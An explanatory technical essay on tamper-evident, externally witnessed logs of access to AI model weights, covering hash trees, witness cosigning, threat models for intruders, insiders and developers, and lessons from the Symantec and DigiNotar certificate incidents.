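# Whose misbehavior an externally witnessed log of access to AI model weights is meant to expose

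## What a weight-access log records and what outside witnesses check

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model works well. Together with a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them in the right order, they make up the model. A weight-access log is a developer's running record of which people and programs have accessed the weights. If outside parties countersign the state of the log at short intervals, nobody inside the developer's systems can rewrite its older entries undetected. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, could use such a log to expose an outside intruder who edits the record or an insider who misuses authorized access. Regulators and business partners could use the same log to expose the developer itself if it misstates where its weights have been.

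### Weights and access events

Model weights attract thieves because a copy works as well as the original. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can close a customer's account but cannot switch off a copy on someone else's hardware. Because copying leaves the original in place, a record of access may be the only trace of a theft.

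An access event occurs when a person or program reads, copies, decrypts, moves, changes or deletes model weights. This definition needs a convention for where one event ends, because a server that loads a model to answer users' questions then reads the weights from its own memory thousands of times a minute. A sensible convention counts the loading as one event and leaves out the later reads, so a user who types a question into a chat window causes no access event.

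Imagine a developer whose systems produce 20,000 access events a day. Programs cause nearly all of them, when servers start up, backup jobs run or training runs save their progress. The developer records each event as a log entry and signs the log's state, which makes it the log operator. Once a minute it issues a checkpoint, a signed statement of how many entries the log holds and of a fingerprint that depends on every entry. (This differs from a machine-learning checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights.) The developer issues 1,440 checkpoints a day, each covering about 14 new entries. Three outside organisations, called witnesses, countersign every checkpoint.

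### A log of four entries, built by hand

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number of fixed length (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same output, so anyone who holds a file's hash can tell whether the file has changed. A single hash of the whole log would expose tampering, but verifying one entry would require all the others. A hash tree avoids this, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) derives the method used below.

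Suppose the log holds four entries. A server loaded the weights, a backup program copied them to a second data centre, an engineer opened one weight file to trace a fault, and a clean-up program deleted an old copy. Write H for the hash function. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, until one number remains:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)    h2 = H(entry 2)    h3 = H(entry 3)    h4 = H(entry 4)
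h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)
R4 = H(h12, h34)
```

The first row holds the leaf hashes and R4 is the root. Altering a single character in entry 2 changes h2, which changes h12, which changes R4. To make a checkpoint, the developer writes three lines containing the log's name, its size (four) and R4, and signs them with a secret key. Others hold the matching public key. C2SP, a community project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software, requires in *tlog checkpoint* that a log operator never sign a checkpoint that contradicts one it signed before.

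Now an evaluation program loads the weights, and the developer adds a fifth entry. Five is not a power of two, so the new leaf has no partner. The developer joins it to the finished tree of four:

```
h5 = H(entry 5)
R5 = H(R4, h5)
```

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log that a checkpoint describes. Suppose a regulator has the text of entry 3 and the signed checkpoint for size five. The developer sends h4, h12 and h5. The regulator hashes the text to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get R4, and combines R4 with h5. If the result equals the signed R5, entry 3 is in the log, word for word. The regulator learns nothing about the contents of the other four entries. The proof stays short as the log grows because it needs roughly one hash per level of the tree. After a year the imagined developer has 7.3 million entries, and an inclusion proof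 takes about 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint keeps every entry of an earlier one. To check the step from four entries to five, a witness that has stored R4 needs only h5. It computes H(R4, h5) and compares the result with the new signed root. If the developer had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the new root would be computed from a different four-entry tree, and the two values would not match.

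The step from five entries to six shows the general case, because the old root R5 appears nowhere in the new tree. The sixth leaf pairs with the fifth, and the new root is R6 = H(R4, H(h5, h6)). This time the developer sends R4, h5 and h6. The witness rebuilds the old root, H(R4, h5), and checks it against the R5 it stored. Then it builds the new root from the same two hashes plus h6. Since the witness computes both roots from the same R4 and h5, the first five entries cannot have changed. The longer example in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, from seven entries to thirteen, works the same way and takes six hashes.

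### How a witness countersigns

The C2SP specification for this exchange is the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. Each witness keeps a list of the logs it serves and their public keys, and for each log it has to store only the last checkpoint it verified. Suppose the imagined developer's log had 7,300,000 entries at noon and has 7,300,014 a minute later.

1. The developer's server sends the witness the old size, a consistency proof of at most 63 hashes, and the new checkpoint.
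2. The witness looks up the log's name and verifies the developer's signature. It refuses if it does not know the log or if no key it trusts made the signature.
3. It compares the old size with the size of the last checkpoint it cosigned for this log. If the two differ it refuses (web error 409) and replies with the size in its own records.
4. It verifies the consistency proof, and refuses if the proof fails (error 422). If the log has not grown at all, the old and new roots must be identical.
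5. It saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its own signature, with the time.

Some refusals suggest misconduct more strongly than others. A size mismatch in step 3 can be innocent. The developer's server may have crashed and lost its place, in which case it reads the witness's figure from the reply and sends a new proof starting there. A failed proof in step 4 is harder to explain innocently, because the developer signed the rejected checkpoint. Software faults can also cause a failed proof, but the protocol allows the witness to keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

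The witness has to compare sizes and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the witness could cosign both checkpoints but keep the smaller one as its latest, and the developer could later submit a different history for the entries in between.

Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, a witness that cosigns a checkpoint states only that this was the largest version of the log it had seen at the given time, and that this version was consistent with every earlier version it had seen. For new deployments, the specification recommends a signature scheme called ML-DSA-44, which resists attack by quantum computers. Each signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older alternative, but three witnesses cosigning 1,440 checkpoints a day would still give the imagined developer only about 10 megabytes of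 signatures to store each day.

The witness also has little work to do. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda added witnesses to a small service that looks up people's encryption keys. He registered it for 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute, the same rate as the imagined developer's. He chose three witnesses and required signatures from any two. Waiting for those signatures added less than a second. His first version had no protection against an operator who hides recent entries by serving an old checkpoint. He fixed this by using the cosignatures' time stamps to check their age.

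Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from a community of engineers who build such logs, points out that one witness is enough to establish that a log only grows. In a group of three, the other two guard against a split view, in which the operator shows different versions of the same log to different audiences.

### The public witness network in 2026

Anyone who runs a log can ask for cosignatures from the Witness Network, a group of public witnesses that configure themselves from a shared, open list of logs. In 2026 much of the network was still in testing. Google ran one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage before real use, while it prepared a production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, a network company's project page, lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness under construction with no launch date. Geomys'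 *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging machine, where the company expects bugs and failures don't page an engineer.

Transparency.dev counted 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built machines held by custodians around the world, but a single team at Google is responsible for all of them. Sigsum, an open-source logging project, publishes a production policy listing the logs and witnesses its users should trust. The policy names three witnesses from three companies with the same parent (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Rudberg calls this a weakness and expects later versions to improve on it.

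IPng Networks tested its staging witness at 600 requests a second across 50,000 logs, and the imagined developer would send one request a minute, so capacity is not the obstacle. The network lacked a choice of production witnesses that are independent of one another and promise to stay up. A developer that wanted three of those in 2026 would probably have had to arrange them by contract. There is some precedent in the messaging app Signal, which keeps a log of its users' encryption keys that three auditors check. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits runs one of the auditors, on software that it wrote from scratch.

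### Witnesses and reviewers

Suppose that entry 7,300,009, written in the minute after noon, records an engineer copying the complete weights to a private laptop. All three witnesses will cosign the next checkpoint, just as they did after the nightly backup, because the protocol gives them sizes, hashes and signatures but never the entries themselves. Transparency.dev gives the example of a log of firmware, the built-in software of devices. A witness to that log cannot tell whether the firmware in it is legitimate, so someone who knows the field has to examine the contents.

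A weight-access log needs a reviewer, a party that may read the entries and judge whether the access was proper. Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to backups that nobody can restore. In his keyserver, users can do the monitoring themselves by looking for keys that somebody else has registered under their own address. Entries about model weights are confidential and don't concern any particular member of the public, so the developer has to appoint a reviewer or accept one that a regulator or partner chooses.

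Because recording and checking are separate jobs, a witness learns almost nothing about what the log contains, so it can be a stranger to the developer or even a competitor. It does see how many entries arrive each minute, and it could tell from a jump from 14 to 400 that something unusual was going on. No witness can detect an access event that never entered the log, because hashes protect only recorded entries.

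The weight-access log is modeled on Certificate Transparency, the public logging of the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue those certificates, and a careless or hacked authority can issue one to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes logs in which anyone can look for suspect certificates. Browsers are eventually meant to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would leave authorities little choice but to log everything. A weight-access log has no comparable enforcement unless the developer builds a gate that withholds the weights until it has logged the request. Without that gate, a program can read the weights and leave no entry. The developer also both supplies the entries and operates the log, two roles that Certificate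 Transparency separates.

A single search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no frontier developer that had announced an externally witnessed log of access to its weights. The search did not cover developers' own websites or research papers, so it may have missed an announcement. The closest match was the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling access to models that a developer hands over to run on a customer's machines. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside sealed-off hardware, released it in September 2026. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves cryptographically that it meets the developer's conditions, and a key broker then releases the decryption key only to that machine. OPAQUE ran the exchange on real chips, though the public demonstration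 uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Pogorelec mentions no log that outsiders countersign. The key broker would be a good place to keep one, since a machine cannot decrypt the weights without the key.

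## What it means for a log to expose someone

Suppose the developer has built its log into a key broker, and a witness refuses a checkpoint because the consistency proof fails. The failure shows that the log no longer matches the version the witness previously countersigned. It does not show whether anyone misused the weights, who altered the log, or whether a court would accept the failed proof as evidence. People who expect a log to "expose" misconduct may mean any of these four results, and a log that achieves one may not achieve the next.

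### Four results under one name

Someone can alter the log even when every access was proper. Suppose an administrator notices that entry 7,300,002 contains an engineer's home address and deletes it. The next consistency proof fails, so all three witnesses refuse the checkpoint. The administrator has broken the rule against editing old entries, but no weights went anywhere they should not have.

A reviewer can also establish that an access was improper without learning who was responsible. For example, an entry may record that the account "maintenance" copied the complete weights to a private laptop, when forty engineers know that account's password. Even finding that the access was improper depends on a written rule. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which networked computers keep tamper-evident logs and check one another's, and notes that such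 checks enforce the rules only as written. If a shared storage network lets its members declare how much space they will contribute, and zero is a valid answer, a member who contributes nothing has committed no fault that a log could show. Similarly, if a developer has no policy on private laptops, a log could not show that an engineer who copied weights to one had broken a rule.

A log can identify who misbehaved without providing enough evidence to prove it to others. Many logging systems protect each entry with a message authentication code, a tag that is computed and checked with the same secret key. If the developer's security team holds that key, it can confirm that an entry naming a particular engineer is genuine. A judge has less reason to be convinced, because anyone who can check the tag could also have forged it. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the public key that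 checks them cannot create them. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of logs built for transparency, notes that admissibility in court also depends on how people exchanged and stored the data. Whoever designs a log therefore needs to know beforehand where its evidence will be used.

In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, a computer is "exposed" if another computer holds evidence of its misbehavior that any third party can verify, and "suspected" if it has merely failed to answer. Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots would expose the log operator, unless somebody had stolen its signing key. A developer whose server stops sending checkpoints is only suspected, because a network fault looks the same from outside. The suspicion ends when the missing proofs arrive. Under the system's assumptions, an innocent computer may be suspected for a while but is never exposed.

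### What public logs showed about Symantec

Certificate Transparency provides a real example. In 2015, Google learned that the certificate authority Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the public logs. Google shared them with the other organisations that decide which authorities browsers and devices trust, so that they could check the finding themselves. Six days later, Symantec announced another 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

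Nobody had altered the logs. They showed improper acts, tied those acts to an institution by its signature, and let outsiders verify all this against the institution's own account. A log can therefore prove misconduct even when nobody has tampered with it. A developer that advertises only its log's resistance to tampering omits this use, which was the one that mattered here.

The logs did not show which people were responsible. Symantec blamed "a violation by specific individuals of established policies", but no one could check this from the certificates, which carried the company's signature and no employee's. Google asked for an outside audit to determine, among other things, whether employees could have used the test tool to obtain certificates whose private keys they controlled, and whether Symantec protected its internal audit log from tampering. The logs were also incomplete, because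 authorities did not yet have to log ordinary certificates. Sleevi writes that logging them might have revealed the problem sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to support logging for every certificate it issued from June 2016.

### A logger that is honest until a break-in

Cryptographers have designed tamper-evident logs against two different opponents. The older approach, forward integrity, assumes that a computer can be trusted to keep its log until an attacker takes it over, and aims to protect the entries written before then. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) defines this protection for systems with shared secret keys and applies it to access logs that have to survive break-ins.

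Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a construction in the same year. The logging machine begins with a secret key A0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out encryption, it does the following for entry number j:

```
Yj = H(Yj-1, entry j)        chain the entry to all earlier ones
Zj = MAC(Aj, Yj)             compute a tag with the current key
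Aj+1 = H(Aj)                 derive the next key, then erase Aj
```

An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds the key A101 in memory. He cannot run the hash function backwards to get A100, so he cannot compute a valid tag for an altered version of entry 100 or any earlier entry. He can delete the whole file, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next makes contact. Because the trusted machine has A0, it can recompute every key and check every tag.

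Schneier and Kelsey call the logging machine "untrusted", although they do not generally expect anyone to compromise it. If an attacker does, they say, he controls what the machine writes from then on, and no cryptography can prevent that. He could even add entries for a phony attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when the break-in happened. They also concede that their scheme would be unnecessary if the logging machine had a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it could then send each entry there as it wrote it. The imagined developer comes close to that arrangement by submitting a checkpoint every minute, although its witnesses receive hashes rather than entries.

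The same opponent still appears in current research. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, count a log as unaltered if the attacker has changed only entries made after he gained full control of the machine. Their main worry is that an attacker can gain control in the short gap between an event and its capture, then erase the traces of his break-in before the system has protected them. Their system, Nitro, therefore computes the tag when the event occurs instead of queuing the event.

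Zhao and colleagues also found that, under heavy load and without any attacker, the other logging systems they tested lost between 31 and 98 percent of their records, while Nitro lost almost none. An omission, meaning an access event that never entered the log, can thus result from an overloaded machine as well as from misconduct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) keeps Schneier and Kelsey's boundary in a system that records the actions of AI agents. It lists completeness as a non-goal, so the system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event will reach it.

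### A logger that nobody trusts

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the logger is honest when the log begins. In their design, clients produce events, a logger stores them and signs commitments to its state, which correspond to the checkpoints of a weight-access log, and auditors demand proofs. A malicious logger may rewrite past entries, abandon one version of the log for another, or show different versions to different people.

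Their security goal is historical consistency. Take two checkpoints, Cj and the later Ck, and an entry number i that both cover. Suppose an auditor has accepted three proofs:

1. a consistency proof from Cj to Ck,
2. an inclusion proof that entry i under Cj has the text X,
3. an inclusion proof that entry i under Ck has the text X′.

If a valid consistency proof links two checkpoints, the developer cannot prove one version of an entry against the first and a different version against the second. For example, once a regulator has verified that entry 3 describes an engineer opening a weight file, the developer cannot later prove to a business partner that entry 3 describes a routine backup. The definition does not cover events that were never logged or checkpoints that nobody compares.

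Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible and that auditors compare commitments from several sources. Whether a single honest witness can protect the imagined developer's partners depends on how many signatures the partners require. If they require all three, one honest witness is enough to prevent a split view, because it will never cosign two conflicting versions. If they accept any two, as Valsorda's keyserver does, one dishonest witness can get two signatures on each version by cosigning both while each honest witness cosigns a different one. The fraud then lasts until somebody compares the two versions.

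Crosby and Wallach's other assumption is that a client is honest while it inserts an event, when it has to submit the event correctly and immediately pass the logger's new commitment to the auditors. If the client conspires with the logger after that, the two still cannot remove the event undetected. This works well if clients and logger belong to different organisations. With a weight-access log, the developer controls both, so it can violate the assumption and hide a copy of the weights by instructing its software never to submit the event.

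The choice of opponent also changes what auditors have to do. Forward integrity assumes the logger is honest until a break-in and doesn't protect entries made afterward, so nobody needs to check that the log contains an entry written a second ago. This check is essential against a logger that may be dishonest from the start, because it could otherwise leave the entry out without being caught. Checking often is practical only if each check uses little data, as it does with Crosby and Wallach's tree. Proving that a random event was in a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes, whereas an older hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

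### Blaming the right party

A proof that something went wrong can still point at the wrong party. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, treat correct blame as the main goal of Certificate Transparency and analyze whether the system achieves it. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and proves their absence, on the assumption that the cryptography itself is perfect. Certificate authorities, logs and monitors can all be corrupt in their model. (A monitor reads log entries on behalf of a website's owner, much as a reviewer would read a weight-access log.)

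The violation they care about occurs when a browser accepts a certificate whose contents the authority never properly verified. A set of tests then examines the available evidence and names culprits. Treitz and Künnemann require several properties of these tests, of which three carry over easily to model weights:

- *Verifiability* means that the tests name somebody if a violation took place, and nobody if none did.
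- *Minimality* rules out superfluous names. If copying the weights takes approval from two engineers and both conspire, both belong on the list. If one of them could have done it alone, adding her colleague breaks this condition.
- *Uniqueness* means that everyone on the list really departed from the rules.

Earlier cryptographic work on certificates guaranteed at most that the evidence would identify some responsible party. Treitz and Künnemann require it to identify every culprit and no innocent party. Plain Certificate Transparency meets that standard only if the logs are honest. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours. Browsers require promises from two different logs but do not check that the logs keep them. A corrupt authority and a corrupt log can therefore give a victim's browser a rogue certificate with a valid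 promise, and show the monitor a log that omits the certificate. Verifiability fails because the monitor finds nothing wrong and so blames nobody. Browsers accept promises from a pool of seven or eight logs, and an attacker can choose which two to use, so all but one of the logs must be honest.

Auditing the signed promises removes the need for honest logs. Chrome users who opt in send a random selection of the promises and certificates they encounter to a monitor run by Google. Because the monitor has the certificate itself, it can blame the authority for issuing it and the log for hiding it. This works only for certificates that somebody audits. If each certificate has a probability p of being in the sample, an attacker who uses n rogue certificates gets caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 63 percent when p is 1 percent and n is 100. A dishonest monitor could also receive a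 rogue certificate and not report it. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy: the monitor signs a receipt for everything it gets, so that a website's owner who later discovers the certificate can prove that the monitor received it and kept quiet.

Honest logs are still needed even with gossip, in which browsers share a log's signed checkpoints with monitors. A monitor can detect that a log has shown two versions of itself and correctly blame the log. But a checkpoint contains no certificate, so the monitor cannot tell whether an authority did anything wrong. A malicious log could even create a false alarm by hiding a legitimate certificate.

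Cosignatures on a weight-access log have the same limitation as gossip. They can prove that a log operator contradicted itself, but not that an engineer stole anything. To prove an omission from the log, an outsider would need something like the signed promise. For example, the developer could be required to give one to a cloud provider each time it moved weights onto the provider's machines.

Treitz and Künnemann also assume that monitors know the truth about the certificates they check. That is realistic for websites, because an owner knows which certificates he ordered. Model weights have no comparable owner outside the developer. The developer knows which accesses it approved, so it can check its engineers well, but nobody else has the knowledge to check the developer in the same way.

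### What each suspect controls

An intruder is an outsider who has broken into the developer's systems. An insider is someone who uses access the developer gave them for a purpose it did not approve. The developer itself becomes a suspect when it misstates its custody record, its account of where every copy of the weights is, who has had access and when.

A person's motive and character matter less to the design of a log than which of five things the person can reach: the computer that hosts the log, valid credentials for the weights, the key that signs the log's checkpoints, the capture points (where software detects an access and creates an entry), and the rules on which events belong in the log.

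| What the suspect controls | Intruder | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log's host | Yes, after breaking into it | No | Yes |
| Valid credentials | Only stolen ones | Yes, for approved purposes | Yes, and it issues everyone else's |
| The signing key | No, unless the break-in reaches it | No | Yes |
| The capture points | Only on machines under the intruder's control | No, but may know a route around them | Yes |
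| The rules on what to log | No | No | Yes, unless a law or contract fixes them |

Some real suspects, such as an administrator who runs the log's host, belong in two columns. The clear cases come first because they show which power each defence has to withstand.

The developer has every power in the table, so if it cannot alter a countersigned entry undetected despite owning the host and the key, neither can an insider or an intruder who temporarily controls them. But misbehavior can also go unexposed without any alteration. An insider may leave a true and complete entry and hope that nobody reads it, which gives a witness no alteration to detect. A developer may be able to hide its misbehavior by never creating an entry.

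Forward integrity stops an intruder from rewriting earlier entries because the logging machine erased its old keys before he arrived. It doesn't stop the developer, who was there at the start and can keep a copy of the initial key A0, derive every later key from it, and produce valid tags for an invented history. Schneier and Kelsey mention as one application a computer whose own operator wants to rewrite its log, but their scheme helps there only if the operator never kept an early key.

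Personal credentials have a similar weakness. If every engineer has her own account, the log can show which one copied the weights, which solves the problem of the forty people sharing one password. But the developer issues those accounts and could create an entry in the name of an engineer who was on holiday. A company under suspicion might do this to shift blame. Hicks uses "non-frameability" for the assurance that nobody can falsely blame an honest log server for misbehavior, and employees need a comparable protection. A hardware key that signs each request, and whose secret the developer never holds, would provide much of that protection.

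A reviewer paid by the developer may be useless as a check on the developer, even if excellent at spotting misbehavior by insiders. An outside reviewer still sees only what reaches the log. Hicks concludes that once the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat to the logging itself is whoever decides what to log. Removing confidential details before entries reach the log also gives the developer a chance to remove embarrassing ones.

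Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise recommend different defences for different disputes. For an internal audit, they consider it sufficient to keep hash chains on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two organisations that have agreed on an auditor can use a transparency log or a time-stamping service. For parties that share no trusted intermediary, they publish the log's root hashes on a public blockchain. This costs $2.30 per 100,000 events when each root covers 100 of them, or about 46 cents a day for the imagined developer. In their tests the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view, but an access that the developer never logged would leave no trace on the blockchain.

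Catching an omission requires an independent record, meaning one of the same event kept by a person or organisation that the suspect does not control. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its own log will be in order, and only other stations or a satellite image can reveal the error. Whether a record is independent depends on who is under suspicion. The developer's data centre entry log is independent of an engineer who claims to have been at home, so the security team can use it against her. A regulator who doubts the developer's account cannot rely on the log in the same way, because the developer owns the doors, the badge readers and the computer that stores their records.

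## Outside intruders who edit the log

An outside intruder starts with fewer powers than an insider or the developer, but once he breaks into the machine that hosts the log, he can edit every entry. He has good reason to hide the break-in, because the longer it goes unnoticed, the more he can take. He may also want investigators to suspect somebody else. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, mention attackers who rewrite entries to implicate other users. The developer is the victim here and wants an accurate log, so a defence can rely on its cooperation.

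### How an intruder recomputes a hash chain

Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, a simpler relative of the hash tree. Each entry gets a hash that also covers the previous hash:

```
c1 = H(entry 1)
c2 = H(c1, entry 2)
c3 = H(c2, entry 3)
c4 = H(c3, entry 4)
```

Suppose entry 2 records the intruder copying the weights. If he changes only its text, the text no longer matches the hash c2, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. He therefore replaces c2 as well, then c3 and c4. The hash function is public and uses no secret, so his new chain is as valid as the old one.

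*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work in fields like auditing. In each of 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, moved, deleted or inserted an entry, and the library detected the change every time. The trials did not include recomputing the rest of the chain, which Nakrani acknowledges an attacker who controlled the storage could do. The library took 1.21 seconds on one processor core to check 100,000 entries by recomputing their hashes. At that speed, an intruder could rewrite a full year of the imagined developer's log, 7.3 million entries, in about a minute and a half.

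Signing the chain helps little if the key is on the same machine, because the intruder can sign the altered version too. Some companies keep their keys in a hardware security module, which makes signatures without releasing the key. But the intruder doesn't need to extract the key if the module signs whatever the captured machine submits. According to the security firm Fox-IT's report *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar obtained more than 500 fraudulent certificates this way in 2011.

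The trick fails if somebody else has kept a copy of the old c4, because the altered history produces a different value. A checkpoint held by a witness works the same way. The intruder might instead roll the log back to a point before his break-in and continue from there with an invented history. Crosby and Wallach point out that he then cannot produce a consistency proof between a checkpoint on the abandoned branch and one on the new branch. They also warn that tampering goes undiscovered if the logger knows that nobody will check a particular commitment. Old checkpoints are therefore useful only if somebody compares them with new ones.

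### The exposure window

A checkpoint protects the entries it covers once a witness has it, but an intruder can still rewrite later entries undetected. At 20,000 entries a day, he can rewrite at most about 14 if checkpoints are made every minute, about 833 if they are hourly, and all 20,000 if they are daily. If he arrives at a random moment, he will find half as many on average.

An intruder may need to remove only one entry to hide a theft, so the time between checkpoints matters more than the number of entries logged in that time. Copying a terabyte of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over 13 minutes. If the developer logs the access when the copying starts, minute-by-minute checkpoints will have fixed the entry long before the copying ends. With hourly checkpoints, the intruder can start just after one, finish copying, and still have about 45 minutes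 to break into the log's host and delete the entry.

This calculation assumes that the intruder reaches the weights before the log. If he takes over the log's host first, he can drop the entry recording his access as it arrives, and no checkpoint will cover it. The developer should therefore keep the log and the weights on different machines with separate administrator accounts, so that taking over one does not give the intruder control of the other.

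An intruder can also lengthen the window by blocking checkpoints. If the witness raises an alarm only when the third checkpoint in a row is missing, the window lasts three minutes and covers about 42 entries. A longer grace period causes fewer false alarms but gives the intruder more time.

### What forward-secure keys add

The logging machine can also tag each entry with a key that it then replaces and erases, a technique Schneier and Kelsey published. Suppose the witness cosigns a checkpoint at noon, the machine writes seven more entries, and the intruder takes over the log's host 30 seconds after noon. No checkpoint covers those seven entries, but he cannot alter their text undetected because the machine has already erased the keys that made their tags.

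An intruder may still be able to delete the newest entries. If the fifth of seven entries records his break-in, he can cut the last three. The remaining four still have valid tags, so the log looks as if nothing else had happened. Yavuz and colleagues call this a truncation attack and report that the older schemes with shared secret keys are vulnerable to it. The remedy is a running signature for the whole log, which the machine updates with every entry while erasing the previous version. To end the log after the fourth entry, the intruder would need the signature from that point, which the machine has erased.

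Yavuz and colleagues build such a scheme, LogFAS, in which anyone with the public key can check the log without help from a trusted server. A check takes the same number of computationally demanding operations however long the log is. But a key centre has to generate the signing keys in advance for a fixed maximum number of entries.

For the imagined developer, forward-secure keys would protect about seven additional entries in an average break-in, or about 10,000 if checkpoints were daily. The keys are most useful on machines that can rarely reach a witness, such as servers in an isolated data centre.

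As Schneier and Kelsey conceded, nothing protects entries made after the takeover. The intruder's false entries receive genuine tags and are included in a genuine checkpoint. But once a witness has cosigned that checkpoint, the intruder cannot revise the entries, even if he later finds that they contradict the building's door records.

### Choosing a witness against intruders

A witness against intruders must be out of their reach and receive checkpoints often. It doesn't need to read entries, because the developer's own staff can do that, and it doesn't need to distrust the developer. Another department of the same company can therefore serve as the witness, if an intruder who takes over the log's host cannot also get into that department's systems.

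| | Separate security domain in the company | Timestamping service | Public witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Hashes, or full copies of entries | One hash at a time | Checkpoints and consistency proofs |
| Who compares old and new states | The developer's security team | The developer, using saved receipts | The witness, before it signs |
| What the intruder would have to do | Break into a second part of the same company | Delete the receipts | Break into an unrelated organisation |
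| Main weakness | Shared passwords, staff or network links | It stamps a rewritten log as readily as the original | Few production services in 2026 |

Of these options, only a separate domain can restore what the intruder deleted, because it can store the entries themselves. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend putting a logging server behind a unidirectional gateway, which lets data in but not out. An intruder on the sending side can still send the server false entries, but he cannot log in through the gateway to edit old ones.

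Such separation can be weaker than it looks on a network diagram. DigiNotar divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall had 156 rules, many of them exceptions for traffic between segments. The intruder broke into a public web server on 17 June 2011 and reached the segment with the certificate servers two weeks later. Suspicious traffic suggested he might have gained some access to the company's backup site as well, so any checkpoints kept there might not have been safe.

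Nakrani proposes a timestamping service as the outside anchor for AuditWeave. Such a service signs a hash together with the time, which proves that the hash existed by then. The developer has to store the signed receipts where the intruder cannot delete them and later check the log against them.

A public witness makes the comparison itself. One witness is enough against an intruder, since the developer does not want to recruit a dishonest one. But the witness protocol returns a refusal to the server that sent the request, which the intruder may control. The intruder could discard the error message and leave the developer unaware. The witness therefore needs another way to reach the security team, such as a telephone number agreed in advance.

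The imagined developer could combine two of the options by sending full entries to a separate domain as it writes them and checkpoints to an outside witness every minute. That would shrink the window for most entries to a fraction of a second, but the intruder could still cut the connection. One reason Yavuz and colleagues give for not relying only on a remote server is that nobody can guarantee timely delivery while an attacker is interfering. The developer therefore has to treat a silent connection as a possible attack.

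### What entries must show

After a break-in, investigators need to know which log entries they can still trust. If an intruder took control of one server at 3 a.m., investigators should distrust that server's entries from then on and keep the rest. They can do this only if every entry names the machine it came from. Each machine should also sign its entries with its own key, so that an intruder on one server can't forge entries from another.

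Each entry needs two numbers, one assigned by the log and one by the machine that sends it. The log numbers entries in the order they arrive, so its numbers have no gap where an entry failed to arrive. If a machine's numbers jump from 411 to 413, entry 412 went missing on the way.

An intruder can set the clock on a machine he controls, so the time written in a log entry may be false. The witness's timestamps limit when the entry could have been added, so he can't pass off a new entry as one from earlier in the day. If the checkpoint cosigned at 12:01 covers an entry and the one cosigned at 12:00 does not, the entry was added between those times, even if it is dated 9:15.

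To tell a quiet machine from one whose logging somebody has switched off, the developer also needs heartbeats, which are entries that a machine writes at fixed intervals even when nobody has accessed the weights. If the key broker runs on five machines and each writes one heartbeat a minute, they add 7,200 entries a day. Each heartbeat should include the number of the machine's latest access entry, so that the log's host can check whether it has received every entry. Heartbeats catch only an intruder who stops the logging altogether, because one who controls a broker machine can keep its heartbeats going while suppressing selected entries.

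### DigiNotar, 2011

At 2:13 a.m. on 2 July 2011, somebody, presumably the intruder at DigiNotar, used the cruder method and switched off logging on the server that issued government certificates. Logging resumed at 10:12 a.m. A heartbeat every minute, with an alarm after three misses, would have warned staff before 2:20 a.m., eight days before the intruder issued his first rogue certificate. The log of another certificate server has a gap of about six and a half hours on 11 July, the night after he used that server to issue nearly 200 certificates.

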